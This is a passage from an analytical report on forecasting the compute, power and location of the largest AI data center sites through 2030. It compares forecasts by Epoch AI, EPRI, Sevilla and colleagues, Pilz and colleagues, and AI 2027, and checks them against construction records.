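The term S / p is the efficiency of the hardware, in operations per second for each watt.

Epoch AI's 10 GW design, described earlier, has 3.7 million GPUs with a combined peak of about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second. In a 100-day run (8.64 million seconds) at 30% utilization, the GPUs complete 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> operations, which matches the size of the run in that design.

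Colossus 2, with 1,475,000 H100e, has a peak of 2.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations per second. On the same assumptions, it could complete 7.6 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations in 100 days. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which Colossus 2 could complete in a week.

Such a gap is normal. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company systems were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. Companies also divide a site's chips among many jobs. A forecast of the largest site therefore does not predict the size of the largest training run.

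Two of the factors have little room to grow. Training runs typically reach a utilization of 30–40%, according to EPRI, so even perfect utilization would only about triple the compute. Duration has a limit because a developer who starts later gets better chips and algorithms. Suppose these improve at a rate g and a run keeps the ones it started with. The useful work it can finish by a given deadline is then proportional to

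T × e<sup>−gT</sup>

which is largest when T = 1 / g. EPRI cites a finding that runs should last no longer than 14 to 15 months, which corresponds to a combined improvement of about 2.3-fold a year. Sustained growth in training compute has to come mainly from more chips and faster ones.

### Extending past growth

A quantity that grows by the same factor every year forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Forecasters fit the line

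ln y = a + b × t

to past systems, where y is the quantity and t the time in years. The yearly growth factor is e<sup>b</sup>, and the doubling time is ln 2 / b. To make a projection, they extend the line.

Pilz and colleagues took the 389 operational systems they were most confident about from their dataset of about 500, and fitted trend lines to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up. Performance doubled every nine months, because the number of chips per system and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year.

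| | xAI's Colossus, March 2025 | Growth per year | Leading system, June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance (16-bit operations per second) | 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 2.5-fold | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Chips | 200,000 | 1.6-fold | 2 million |
| Power, including cooling | 300 MW | 2.0-fold | 9 GW |
| Hardware cost | $7 billion | 1.9-fold | $200 billion |

The projected performance equals about 20 million H100e. Pilz and colleagues thought companies could probably get the chips and the money, given the growth of chip production and commitments such as the $500 billion Stargate project. They saw power as the main obstacle, because no existing industrial facility uses anything close to 9 GW, and suggested that companies might spread training across several locations.

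So far, the largest site has grown faster than their trend. Applying the table's growth rates to Colossus in March 2025 gives about 1 GW and 1 million H100e at the end of November 2026. Colossus 2 has about 1.6 GW, including cooling and losses, and almost 1.5 million H100e. From that level, power would need to grow only 1.6-fold a year to reach 9 GW by June 2030.

The projected system may also need less power than 9 GW. At that power, it would have about 2,200 H100e per megawatt, and Vera Rubin racks at their middle power profile already provide about 2,300 after allowing for other equipment and cooling. But part of this gain comes from the unit, because H100e is based on 8-bit operations, which Nvidia has sped up more than the 16-bit operations in the projection.

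### Doubling every 7 months, or every 10

Epoch AI fitted two newer trends to the record for the largest single site. In June 2026, it found that the record for compute had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every 7 months. In September, it found that the record for IT power had grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, doubling every 10 months.

The difference between the two rates is the improvement in efficiency. It comes to 3.3 / 2.3 = 1.43-fold a year, and the doubling time is

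1 / (1/7 − 1/10) ≈ 23 months

This is close to the improvement of roughly 40% a year in AI hardware that Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports, and somewhat faster than the 34% a year that Pilz and colleagues found for whole systems. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the growth in compute came from more power and the rest from better chips.

Both trends rest on very few points. The power trend uses six records, and in two of them Amazon's New Carlisle site exceeded its own previous record. The regression gives a 90% confidence interval for growth of 1.9- to 2.7-fold a year, or a doubling time of 8 to 13 months. This interval does not fully reflect errors in the records. Epoch AI expects a start date to be within six months of the true one only 80% of the time, and the power estimates have the margin of error described earlier.

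To see how much such errors matter, the researchers changed the six sizes and dates at random 10,000 times and fitted a new line each time. The growth rates ranged from 1.5- to 2.9-fold a year. The low end is probably too low, because random errors in the dates spread the points sideways without changing their height, which tends to flatten the line. A similar test of the compute trend gave growth of 2.3- to 5.1-fold a year.

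A single revision can also change how far the largest site is from the fitted line. When Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 in November 2026, the largest site went from about a fifth below the line to about a tenth below.

The largest site has grown faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that the compute added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips arrive in volume. If the largest site keeps growing 3.3-fold a year while the world total grows more slowly, one site will hold an ever larger share of the world's chips. That can't continue indefinitely, but the largest site now holds only a few percent of the total, so it could continue for several more years.

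### The planned sites fall short of the trend

The power trend can be compared with construction plans. The table starts from 1,246 MW at the end of November 2026 and projects power 18 months ahead at different growth rates.

| Growth per year | Basis | Largest site, end of May 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9-fold | top of the simulated range | 6.2 GW |
| 2.3-fold | central estimate (10-month doubling) | 4.3 GW |
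| 1.9-fold | bottom of the confidence interval | 3.3 GW |
| 1.5-fold | bottom of the simulated range | 2.3 GW |

Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to be the largest site by then, at about 2.3 GW. The plans therefore match only the slowest growth in the table.

Epoch AI also fitted a line with one bend to all 11 records, six past and five planned. Growth was again 2.3-fold a year before the bend, but only 1.5-fold after it, which means doubling every 20 months. The bent line fitted better even after a statistical penalty for its additional parameters. But the bend lies where the measurements end and the plans begin, so it could reflect a real slowdown or only that researchers know less about unbuilt sites.

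Some future sites are certainly missing, because Epoch AI includes a planned site only once construction has started. The fastest builders could open a site in May 2028 without having started construction yet. Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals for sites above 100 MW worldwide in the first half of 2026.

But an unexpected site of the necessary size is unlikely. A site with 4.3 GW of IT power would need about 5.6 GW from the grid or its own power plants, and a developer would have to arrange that supply years in advance. The site would cost about $160 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI believes that its data include most of the sites that will set records through 2028.

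Earlier plans support this view. A list that Epoch AI compiled in 2025 included the future record-holder, Colossus 2, more than a year ahead. Epoch AI listed the cluster at about 1.4 million H100e for 2026, close to its current size. OpenAI's Abilene campus and Microsoft's Atlanta campus reached or exceeded their listed sizes for 2026.

Other plans on the list slipped or changed. Microsoft's Wisconsin campus was due to have 1.8 million H100e in 2026 but had only about 450,000 in May. The list also had Abilene reaching 2.2 GW in 2027. OpenAI's campus there is now planned at 1.2 GW, although Microsoft is building an expansion of its own. If current plans turn out similarly, the largest site in May 2028 is more likely to be below 2.3 GW than above 4 GW.

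Compute should fall short by less than power, because the new sites will have more efficient chips. Epoch AI estimated in June that Meta's Hyperion site would have 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028. It projects that the site will have 1.7 GW of power by then, or about 2,200 H100e per megawatt, almost twice as many as at Colossus 2. Epoch AI described Hyperion as a return to the trend after a pause in 2027. But the fitted line gives about 5.3 million H100e for that date, so Hyperion would still be some 30% below it, near the bottom of the range the researchers consider likely.

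The largest site's power can also grow more slowly even if the industry does not slow down. Companies may prefer several sites of 1 to 2 GW to a single 4 GW site because of the power supply and local consent issues discussed earlier. The number of operating sites above 1 GW would then rise quickly while the power of the largest site barely increased.

Small differences in the growth rate matter much more by 2030. Starting from 1,246 MW, IT power would reach 23 GW in June 2030 if it grew 2.3-fold a year, and 5 GW if it grew 1.5-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues' figure of 9 GW includes cooling and corresponds to about 7 GW of IT power, near the lower end of this range.

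### How much will the supply of power and chips allow?

A trend line doesn't show what might stop the growth. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study for Epoch AI, Sevilla and colleagues tried to identify the possible limits. They began with demand for training compute, which had been growing about 4-fold a year. That rate would lead to a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations in 2030, 5,000 times as many as Llama 3.1 needed.

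The forecasters expected power to grow much less than computation. They expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, a switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed for a given amount of computation by a factor of 24. Training Llama 3.1 took about 27 MW, so a run with 5,000 times as much computation would need about 200 times as much power, or roughly 6 GW.

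They then estimated how large a run each kind of supply would allow.

| Constraint | Supply available by 2030 | Largest run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10<sup>28</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> |
| Power for a network of US campuses | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100e | 10<sup>29</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>30</sup> |
| Bandwidth between campuses | 4–20 Pb/s | 3 × 10<sup>29</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> |
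| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> |
| Delay inside the cluster | – | 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> to 10<sup>32</sup> |

Epoch AI's 2024 report "Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that a training run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP would probably be possible by 2030, and that power would become scarce first, followed by chips.

Sevilla and colleagues based their ceiling for one campus on the plans companies were discussing in 2024, which ranged from Amazon's contract for 960 MW of nuclear power to a rumoured 5 GW Stargate campus. They doubted that a single location could exceed 10 GW, because they expected all the data centers in Northern Virginia, the largest US hub, to need roughly that much in 2030.

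On their assumptions, a 5 GW campus could support the full 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations, four times as many as the 10 GW run calculated above. Training at half the power for about 300 days instead of 100 accounts for a factor of 1.5. The remaining factor of 2.7 has to come mainly from more efficient chips.

For a network of campuses, the forecasters started with total US data center capacity, which they expected to grow from about 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. They expected other uses to take 60 GW of that, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the leading company had a third of the AI capacity and devoted 80% of its share to one training run, the run could use about 8 GW. Each of these steps is uncertain, so the estimate ranges from 2 to 45 GW.

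Sevilla and colleagues did not forecast whether companies would choose to spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required, but they found that the cost of electricity would not determine that choice. Building and running gas plants with carbon capture would have added about 20% to the cost of H100 chips. They expected power to add 40% by 2030, because the price of computing falls faster than its energy use.

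### How the 2024 limits compare with 2026

AI has taken a larger share of US power than Sevilla and colleagues expected. Their central estimate implies that AI capacity would grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 9 GW at the end of 2026. The 99 sites tracked by Epoch AI, most of them in the US, have 15.7 GW of IT power. Even if a third of this capacity were abroad, the rest would exceed the estimate. The database also omits many smaller sites.

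However, the assumed share of US AI power that one company can use for one training run looks too high. Google, the largest owner, had about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than the assumed third. EPRI notes that OpenAI and Google have reported using similar amounts of power for training and for running finished models, so devoting 80% of a company's capacity to a single training run also seems optimistic. If a company had a quarter of the capacity and used half of it for training, a run could use 12.5% of US AI power instead of 26%. Total US AI power would then have to reach about 64 GW to supply the same 8 GW run.

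The projected range for a single campus has held up well. Two sites had passed its lower end of 1 GW by late 2026, and the sizes planned for 2028 are near its middle. For a campus to reach 5 GW in 2030, the size of the largest site would have to grow about 1.5-fold a year, which is roughly the growth rate in current plans.

They also expected the number of AI chips made each year to grow by 30% to 100% annually, limited mainly by high-bandwidth memory and by the advanced packaging that joins memory and processors. The compute the industry adds each year has been growing 2.5-fold annually. If each chip gets about 40% faster a year, chip production must be growing by about 80% a year, which is in the upper part of their range.

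Bandwidth between sites has grown faster than the forecasters assumed, at least over shorter distances. They calculated that a single 51.2 Tb/s network switch from 2024 would need about five seconds to exchange the gradients of a model with 16 trillion parameters. With faster switches and many of them on each link, they expected 4 to 20 Pb/s by 2030. Meta describes 16 to 48 Pb/s between a pair of regions, which is already in the upper part of that range or well above it.

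Training runs are harder to check. If Grok 4, from mid-2025, is still the largest, training compute would have to grow 3.3-fold a year to reach 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by mid-2030. Epoch AI reports faster growth for language models since 2020, roughly 5-fold a year, but much of it came from longer runs and from expanding clusters that were still small.

### EPRI's forecast for a single training run

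EPRI and Epoch AI forecast the power of individual training runs in 2025 with a simple rearrangement of the compute equation:

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in duration × growth in efficiency)

If training compute grows 4-fold a year, while runs get 26% longer and chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, the power required grows 4 / (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27-fold a year, close to the historical rate.

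They assumed that run duration would grow by only 10–20% a year, because runs already last about 100 days and competitors release new models every few months. They expected efficiency to improve by 33–52% a year, with the higher rate including a switch to 8-bit training. Power would then grow 4.2 / (1.2 × 1.52) = 2.3-fold a year in the slowest case and 4.2 / (1.1 × 1.33) = 2.9-fold in the fastest. After allowing for uncertainty in compute growth, they forecast 2.2- to 2.9-fold growth a year. Power per run would rise from about 100 MW in early 2025 to 1–2 GW by 2028 and 4–16 GW by 2030.

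The calculation treats the three rates as independent, though EPRI acknowledges that they are not. If developers cannot extend training runs further, they may accept slower growth in compute instead of buying more power. More efficient chips might lead them to train larger models, which would leave power use unchanged. EPRI also did not model limits on the power supply, and it was unsure whether a 10 GW run would be feasible by 2030, even across several locations.

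The largest publicly known training runs have used much less power than forecast. Growth of 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year implies that the largest run would use about 330 to 490 MW by August 2026. Poleg's *Frontier training power draw*, which uses Epoch AI's model database, reports that the highest power draw on record that month was just over 100 MW. EPRI had already estimated up to 150 MW for xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4.

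Training runs may still be growing, because the database can include only models whose hardware researchers can estimate, and developers disclose little about their newest ones. Over the same period, the largest site grew from about 280 MW to more than 900 MW. Some companies may have run much larger training jobs without publishing the details. They may also have used the additional chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving more users.

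By contrast, EPRI's forecast for the whole industry is proving too low. EPRI assumed 10 GW of AI capacity worldwide in 2025 and growth of 60–70% a year, which gives roughly 20 GW at the end of 2026. The sites in Epoch AI's database alone have 20.4 GW of capacity, including cooling, and they hold less than half of the world's AI compute.

### The compute forecast of AI 2027

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. Its compute forecast, by Romeo Dean, starts from chip production instead of individual sites. Dean expected the world's AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year, from about 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Chip production would grow 1.65-fold a year and chip efficiency 1.35-fold. The leading company would own 15–20% of the total and use about 10 GW.

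The forecast for the world total has been accurate so far. It implies about 19 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold 20 million by then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity then grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate continues, the total will pass 100 million before the end of 2027.

The leading company's share is less certain. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, and its compute would need to grow more than 3-fold a year to reach 15 to 20 million by the end of 2027. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on compute is growing about 3-fold a year and Anthropic's about 4-fold. Each dollar also buys more compute over time, so the companies could reach that range if they can keep raising the money. Epoch AI found that capital spending at five large technology companies was on course to exceed their cash from operations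 in the third quarter of 2026. However, a case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

The 10 GW is a company-wide total. No single site will come close to it in 2027, so the company would have to spread its chips over many campuses. The scenario assumes that billions of dollars' worth of fibre let these campuses work almost as if they were next to each other.

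### Which forecasts include the links?

The table compares what the forecasts assume about each of the main inputs.

| Forecast | Chips | Money | Power | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues | past growth continues | past growth continues | past growth continues, but may be the main obstacle | not modelled |
| Epoch AI, 2026 trends | not modelled | not modelled | past growth continues | not modelled |
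| Sevilla and colleagues | limited by packaging and memory | companies are willing to pay | limited by plans and utility forecasts | bandwidth and delay modelled |
| EPRI | efficiency improves 33–52% a year | enough for compute to keep growing | follows demand, with no supply limit | discussed, not modelled |
| AI 2027 | production grows 1.65-fold a year | investment keeps growing | follows from the number of chips | enough fibre assumed |

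Only Sevilla and colleagues calculated how large a training run the links would allow. For distant campuses, they assumed a fibre loop of 11,000 km, which light takes 55 milliseconds to travel. Each update requires two trips, or 110 milliseconds, so a 300-day run has time for about 240 million updates. If each update used 60 million tokens, the model could process about 10<sup>16</sup> tokens, enough for a run of 6 × 10<sup>31</sup> operations, which is 300 times larger than the run they expected in 2030.

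They also estimated a limit inside the cluster, which they call the latency wall. A model's layers have to run one after another, and chips exchange data along the way, so every update takes a minimum time however many chips are used. Larger batches reduce the number of updates, but only up to the critical batch size. Even their low estimate of the limit, 3 × 10<sup>30</sup> operations, is 15 times the size of the training run they expected.

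None of the forecasts includes the choice between copper and optical links. That choice would affect projected compute mainly through utilization. If better links raised utilization from 30% to 40%, a site could do a third more training with the same power. At the recent rate of growth, the power capacity of the largest site increases by a third in about four months.

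## How do forecasters project where clusters will be built?

For the next two years or so, forecasters can list the sites under construction and estimate when each part will open. For later years, they reason from conditions such as power supply, permits and export rules. Nearly all of the largest sites listed through 2028 are in the United States. So far, the lists have been right about locations and fairly accurate about sizes, but their opening dates have been too early.

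### From a construction site to a forecast

Epoch AI's projections follow four steps:

1. Find sites where construction has started, and divide each one into phases, usually buildings.
2. Estimate when each phase will open, from permits, company statements, typical build times or the date its power supply will be ready.
3. Estimate the IT power of each phase, and convert it to compute using the chips the owner will probably buy at that time.
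4. Move the date back if a delay seems likely.

The Emirati company G42 is building a campus for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* explains how the researchers estimated its construction timeline. A satellite image from November 2025 showed two unfinished buildings of 100 MW each. They looked three to six months behind a similar data center in nearby Ajman, which was over a year late, but construction was moving faster in Abu Dhabi. The researchers therefore expected both projects to open in December 2026. The campus would have reached 1 GW by the third quarter of 2027 if work on eight more buildings had started in December 2025 and each had taken a year and a half. Builders usually stagger such work, so the researchers projected January 2028 instead. The length of that delay is a judgement, and the satellite image is now a year old.

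At other sites, the opening date depends on when power will be available. By September 2026, Meta had completed three of the nine buildings at its Hyperion campus in Louisiana, and several others were nearly finished. But Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* puts the opening at the end of 2028, because the local utility does not expect to finish the first two gas plants until then.

A projection can change even if the building plans stay the same, because it also depends on how forecasters convert those plans to compute. In October 2026, Epoch AI cut its projection for a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, from 3.7 to 2.3 million H100e. Its published chip counts imply two causes. Epoch had assumed that all the chips would be Nvidia's Rubin, but now expected about half to be the older B300. It had also lowered its value for one Rubin chip from 11.3 to 8.8 H100e, which accounts for more than half of the cut.

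### The main sites planned for 2027 and 2028

The table lists ten of the largest, with estimates Epoch AI published between April and November 2026. A dash means Epoch AI gave no IT power for that phase.

| Site | Location | IT power | H100e | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | 1.5 GW | 1.8 million | February 2027 |
| Google Goodnight | Texas | – | 2.0 million | October 2027 |
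| Microsoft, next to Stargate Abilene | Texas | – | 1.5 million | November 2027 |
| Cedar Rapids, probably for Meta | Iowa | – | 2.3 million | November 2027 |
| Stargate UAE | Abu Dhabi | 1.0 GW | 2.0 million | January 2028 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | 1.9 GW | 1.7 million | March 2028 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Wisconsin | 2.3 GW | 4.5 million | May 2028 |
| Stargate Shackelford County | Texas | 1.4 GW | 4.2 million | late 2028 |
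| Stargate New Mexico | New Mexico | 1.8 GW | 4.6 million | late 2028 |
| Hyperion | Louisiana | 1.1 GW | 2.8 million | end of 2028 |

Nine of the ten are in the US, mostly in the Midwest and in a band from New Mexico to Tennessee. Apart from Abu Dhabi, the largest sites Epoch AI listed outside the US in June were in Malaysia and Portugal, with about half a million H100e each. Its researchers look harder for sites in the US, so they may have missed some abroad.

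The source of power differs by region. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven US sites with a combined facility power of more than 9 GW by 2029. The four in Texas and New Mexico generate at least part of their power on site, mostly from gas, so they depend more on turbine deliveries than the other three. Those three, in Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio, rely on the grid and so depend more on utilities.

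### How accurate have the projections been?

In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted the month when each of five sites would probably pass 1 GW of facility power. Its later estimates of IT power, multiplied by its usual allowance for cooling and losses, show roughly when each one did.

| Site | Projected month | Month by later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June |
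| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | not by the end of November |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | not by the end of November |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November |

All five clusters came later than projected, three of them by two to four months. The size projections were more accurate. Colossus 2, for example, is close to the 1.4 million H100 equivalents projected for 2026.

The June 2026 projections covered only the next few months. The last column of this table comes from Epoch AI's later records and its late-November list.

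| Site | Projected in June | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million H100e by 1 July | 1.1 million on 15 June |
| New Carlisle | 820,000 by 21 June | 818,000 on 19 October |
| Prometheus | 1.0 million by 1 October | 770,000 on 30 November |
| Abilene | 1.0 million by 1 November | 1.02 million on 1 November |
| Cedar Rapids | 990,000 by 15 November | below 769,000 at the end of November |

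The Cedar Rapids figure is an inference: the site was not among the five largest in late November, and the fifth had 769,000 H100e.

Both sides of the comparison are Epoch AI's estimates. If its researchers misjudge a site's chips or cooling the same way twice, a wrong projection will look accurate.

Even the current size of a cluster can be uncertain. In June, Epoch AI believed that Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio already had 760,000 H100e, but it later cut its estimate for May to 419,000, according to its *Meta Prometheus*. Meta had put up rows of large tents for the chips, but the gas plants to power them were not ready. In August, an infrared drone video showed heat coming from the roofs of only four tents in a group of six. The 770,000 in the table is also a scheduled figure, which assumes that two gas plants were fully running by 30 November. Epoch AI now expects the site to reach about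 a million H100e in July 2027, nine months later than it projected in June.

Longer-range projections have slipped further. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected the first phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in March 2026 and the whole campus by September 2027. The first building opened in April, a month late, but Microsoft then redesigned the rest of the campus. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now projects completion in May 2028, based on an average build time of two years. The first phase of Hyperion has slipped by almost a year, from January to December 2028. The projected final sizes have barely changed. Epoch AI had expected about 5 million H100e at each campus, and now expects 4.5 and 5.2 million.

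### Announced sites are much less certain

Forecasters need to discount lists that include every announcement much more heavily. Axios reported that when Sightline Climate warned of delays in February 2026, up to 11 GW of the capacity due that year showed no signs of construction. Since a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, little of that capacity could open on time. Yet the firm expected only 30% to 50% of projects to be late, according to *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026). The 11 GW was more than two-thirds of the 16 GW total, so either the projects that had not started were larger than average or the firm was too optimistic.

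SynMax, which sells satellite tracking of construction, found a similar pattern. *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* attributes the shortfall to the steps before a developer clears the land, and reports that projects already under construction are on schedule. SynMax also tested its past forecasts. Developers of 2.2 GW of projects had announced opening dates earlier than SynMax thought construction could finish, and only one of those projects, a 30 MW facility, opened on schedule.

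These findings support Epoch AI's rule of counting only sites where work has begun. But a site can still fall behind after work begins, as Prometheus did after its tents were up. The Financial Times also used SynMax's data to report that about 40% of US projects due in 2026 could be more than three months late, which the companies deny, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.

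TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) applies a simple discount to announced data center capacity worldwide. Companies have announced more than 200 GW, and it projects a little over 100 GW in the next five years.

The rule limits the forecast to two or three years, because a site that will open in 2030 may not break ground until 2028. Forecasters need a different method for later years.

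### Which conditions decide the location?

Some models start with what a developer needs and identify places that offer it. Carnegie's ranking of countries by the return on a new data center is one example. Some conditions in these models matter much more than others.

**Electricity prices** matter less than the size of the power bill suggests. Leaving out the building, the yearly cost of a site is roughly

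H / L + E × p

where H is the price of the hardware, L its useful life in years, E the energy used per year and p the price of energy. For 1 GW of IT power, Epoch AI puts H at $26 billion. If the hardware lasts five years, it costs $5.2 billion a year. The site uses about 8 terawatt-hours a year, which would cost $640 million at $80 per megawatt-hour and half as much at $40. Halving the price of electricity would therefore save $320 million a year, about what the hardware costs in three weeks. A developer would gain more by opening a month earlier than by getting a year of half-price power, so available power attracts sites more than cheap power does.

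**Distance to users** barely matters for training. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, argued in 2024 that training could go wherever there was land and power, while data centers that answer users' questions would stay close to them. Being close matters less when answers are long. A signal takes about 100 milliseconds to cross 10,000 km of fibre and return. At 10 to 25 milliseconds per token, a 500-token answer takes 5 to 12 seconds, so the distance adds only 1% or 2% to the wait. Location matters more for spoken conversation, or where laws require data to stay in the country.

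Permits and local consent can rule out a place, as the votes and pauses of 2026 showed. They are hard to model because they can change within months.

Governments can also choose the location. China's "Eastern Data, Western Compute" programme moves computing to western regions with cheaper electricity. Hanso (2025) reports that the programme's target was a national total of 300 exaFLOPS (3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second on 32-bit numbers) by 2025. Forecasters can learn from a state plan where the buildings will go, but not whether there will be enough chips to fill them.

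**Export controls** limit where those chips can be sold. The US restricts sales of advanced accelerators to China and sets conditions on sales to some other countries. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would have given it more AI compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the shipment would have equaled 3 million H100e, slightly more than the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk estimated Chinese companies could use at the end of 2025. Approving these exports could therefore have doubled China's supply and filled several gigawatt campuses.

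In Abu Dhabi, limits on chip purchases may delay the cluster more than construction does. Reported agreements allow G42 or Oracle to acquire 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Epoch AI's projection of 2.0 million H100e is equivalent to about 100,000 Blackwell and 200,000 Rubin chips, or three years' allowance. If the first year was 2026, the last third of the chips could not arrive before 2028, even if all ten buildings were ready.

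### Would most new capacity have to be built outside the US?

The best-known forecast based on national power supply comes from the same Institute for Progress paper, which estimated that AI data centers worldwide could need more than 130 GW of additional power by 2030. US generation was on course to grow by only 30 GW, and other industries would need part of that. Much of the growth would also come from wind and solar, which the paper described as mostly unsuitable for data centers that run day and night. It concluded that most new AI capacity would have to be built abroad if that trend continued.

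The paper's demand estimate was uncertain. It assumed that chip shipments would grow 50% a year, from 4.8 million in 2023 to about 40 million in 2030, but that growth rate would give about 80 million. Reaching 40 million requires only 35% a year. The paper also put the growth in AI power demand at 60% to 330% of the growth in US generation. With 30 GW of new generation, that is 18 to 99 GW, so the US could have supplied all of it at the low end.

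Two years later, at the end of November 2026, the five largest sites are all still in the US, as are the five that Epoch AI expects to be the largest by 2028. Total capacity is harder to judge, because Epoch AI's database covers less than half of the world's AI compute and is biased towards US sites.

The forecast's weak point was that it treated the growth of US generation as a limit. Developers have installed their own gas turbines at Colossus 2, Prometheus and several Stargate sites. The existing grid also has spare capacity outside peak hours, and Norris and colleagues estimate that it could serve 76 GW of new demand from customers willing to cut their use briefly. The forecast was partly a warning, since the Institute for Progress had itself recommended such on-site generation as the quickest way to keep new clusters in the US.

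The argument could still apply to the end of the decade. Turbine makers are taking reservations for 2031, and new transmission lines take about ten years. Epoch AI considers it plausible that by 2030 the US will have more than 50 GW of AI capacity and the world more than 100 GW. If the totals are close to 50 and 100 GW, about half of the capacity would be outside the US, even with US growth well above the 30 GW that the Institute for Progress expected for all uses.

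### Can the US keep the largest sites?

There is a strong case that most of the largest clusters will be in the US through 2028, because construction has already begun. In June, Epoch AI expected ten sites to reach about a million H100e by April 2028, and nine of them were in the US. A competitor that broke ground today would need to match the fastest builders to open a comparable site by then. US companies also own most of the world's AI chips, and they have land, gas and experienced builders at home.

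After 2028, much depends on politics and equipment. A long pause in Texas would directly affect three of the ten sites in the table if it covered projects under construction, and five if neighbouring New Mexico and Louisiana did the same. Plans also change for commercial reasons. After OpenAI dropped its planned expansion at Abilene, Microsoft made a deal with the same developer, Crusoe, for the adjacent site. The chips will still go to Abilene, so a forecast of where clusters will be built can be right even if it names the wrong company.

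### A shift to the Gulf or Southeast Asia

The Gulf states have cheap energy and the money to build before they have customers. The Abu Dhabi campus is planned to reach 5 GW, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). That would make it larger than any site now under construction, but in the latest image, construction had visibly started on only the first 200 MW.

Saudi plans are at an earlier stage. In 2025 Epoch AI listed a 1.5 GW campus at Neom, a planned city on the Red Sea, with the first 300 MW due in 2028, and marked its status as uncertain. The developers had signed a $5 billion agreement. Epoch AI estimates that construction costs $12 billion per gigawatt, excluding chips, so $5 billion would pay for a little over 400 MW of buildings.

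The Gulf also has risks that a model based only on energy and capital leaves out. TechInsights cited the conflict with Iran as a threat to data center plans in April 2026. Gulf sites also need American chips, so the US government can slow them at any time.

Malaysia has made more progress. The campus in Johor was due to reach 490,000 H100e in October 2026, and Epoch AI now estimates 584,000, making it one of the few sites outside the US to beat its projection. Southeast Asia is also close to Chinese customers who cannot buy Nvidia's best chips at home. Their demand depends on US rules continuing to let Chinese companies use such chips abroad.

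### Chinese growth on domestic chips

China's advantage is electricity. According to the Institute for Progress, China has added an average of 50 GW of generation a year since 2010, ten times the growth the institute expected in the US. Power isn't the only factor that decides location, because if it were, the largest clusters would be under construction in Inner Mongolia.

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, reportedly plans a data centre of about 1 GW in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. It would use Huawei's Ascend chips and could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. The details come from unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek has not confirmed them.

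A gigawatt of Ascend chips provides far less computing power than a gigawatt of Nvidia chips. Epoch AI expects the next building at nearby Horinger to add about 135 MW and 37,000 H100 equivalents with Ascend 950 chips. At the same ratio, DeepSeek's site would have about 270,000 H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of what Abilene has now. The site would need about 560,000 chips, so the 160,000 accelerators that TechNode reported would fill less than a third of it.

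Supplying that many chips would be difficult. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, worth 880,000 H100e, compared with 23 million H100e for Nvidia. DeepSeek's site alone would take more than a third of Huawei's output. The main shortage is high-bandwidth memory. By 2028 Nvidia should have 11 times as much of it as Huawei can get from Chinese factories, and should produce 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together these would give Nvidia about 99 times Huawei's output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

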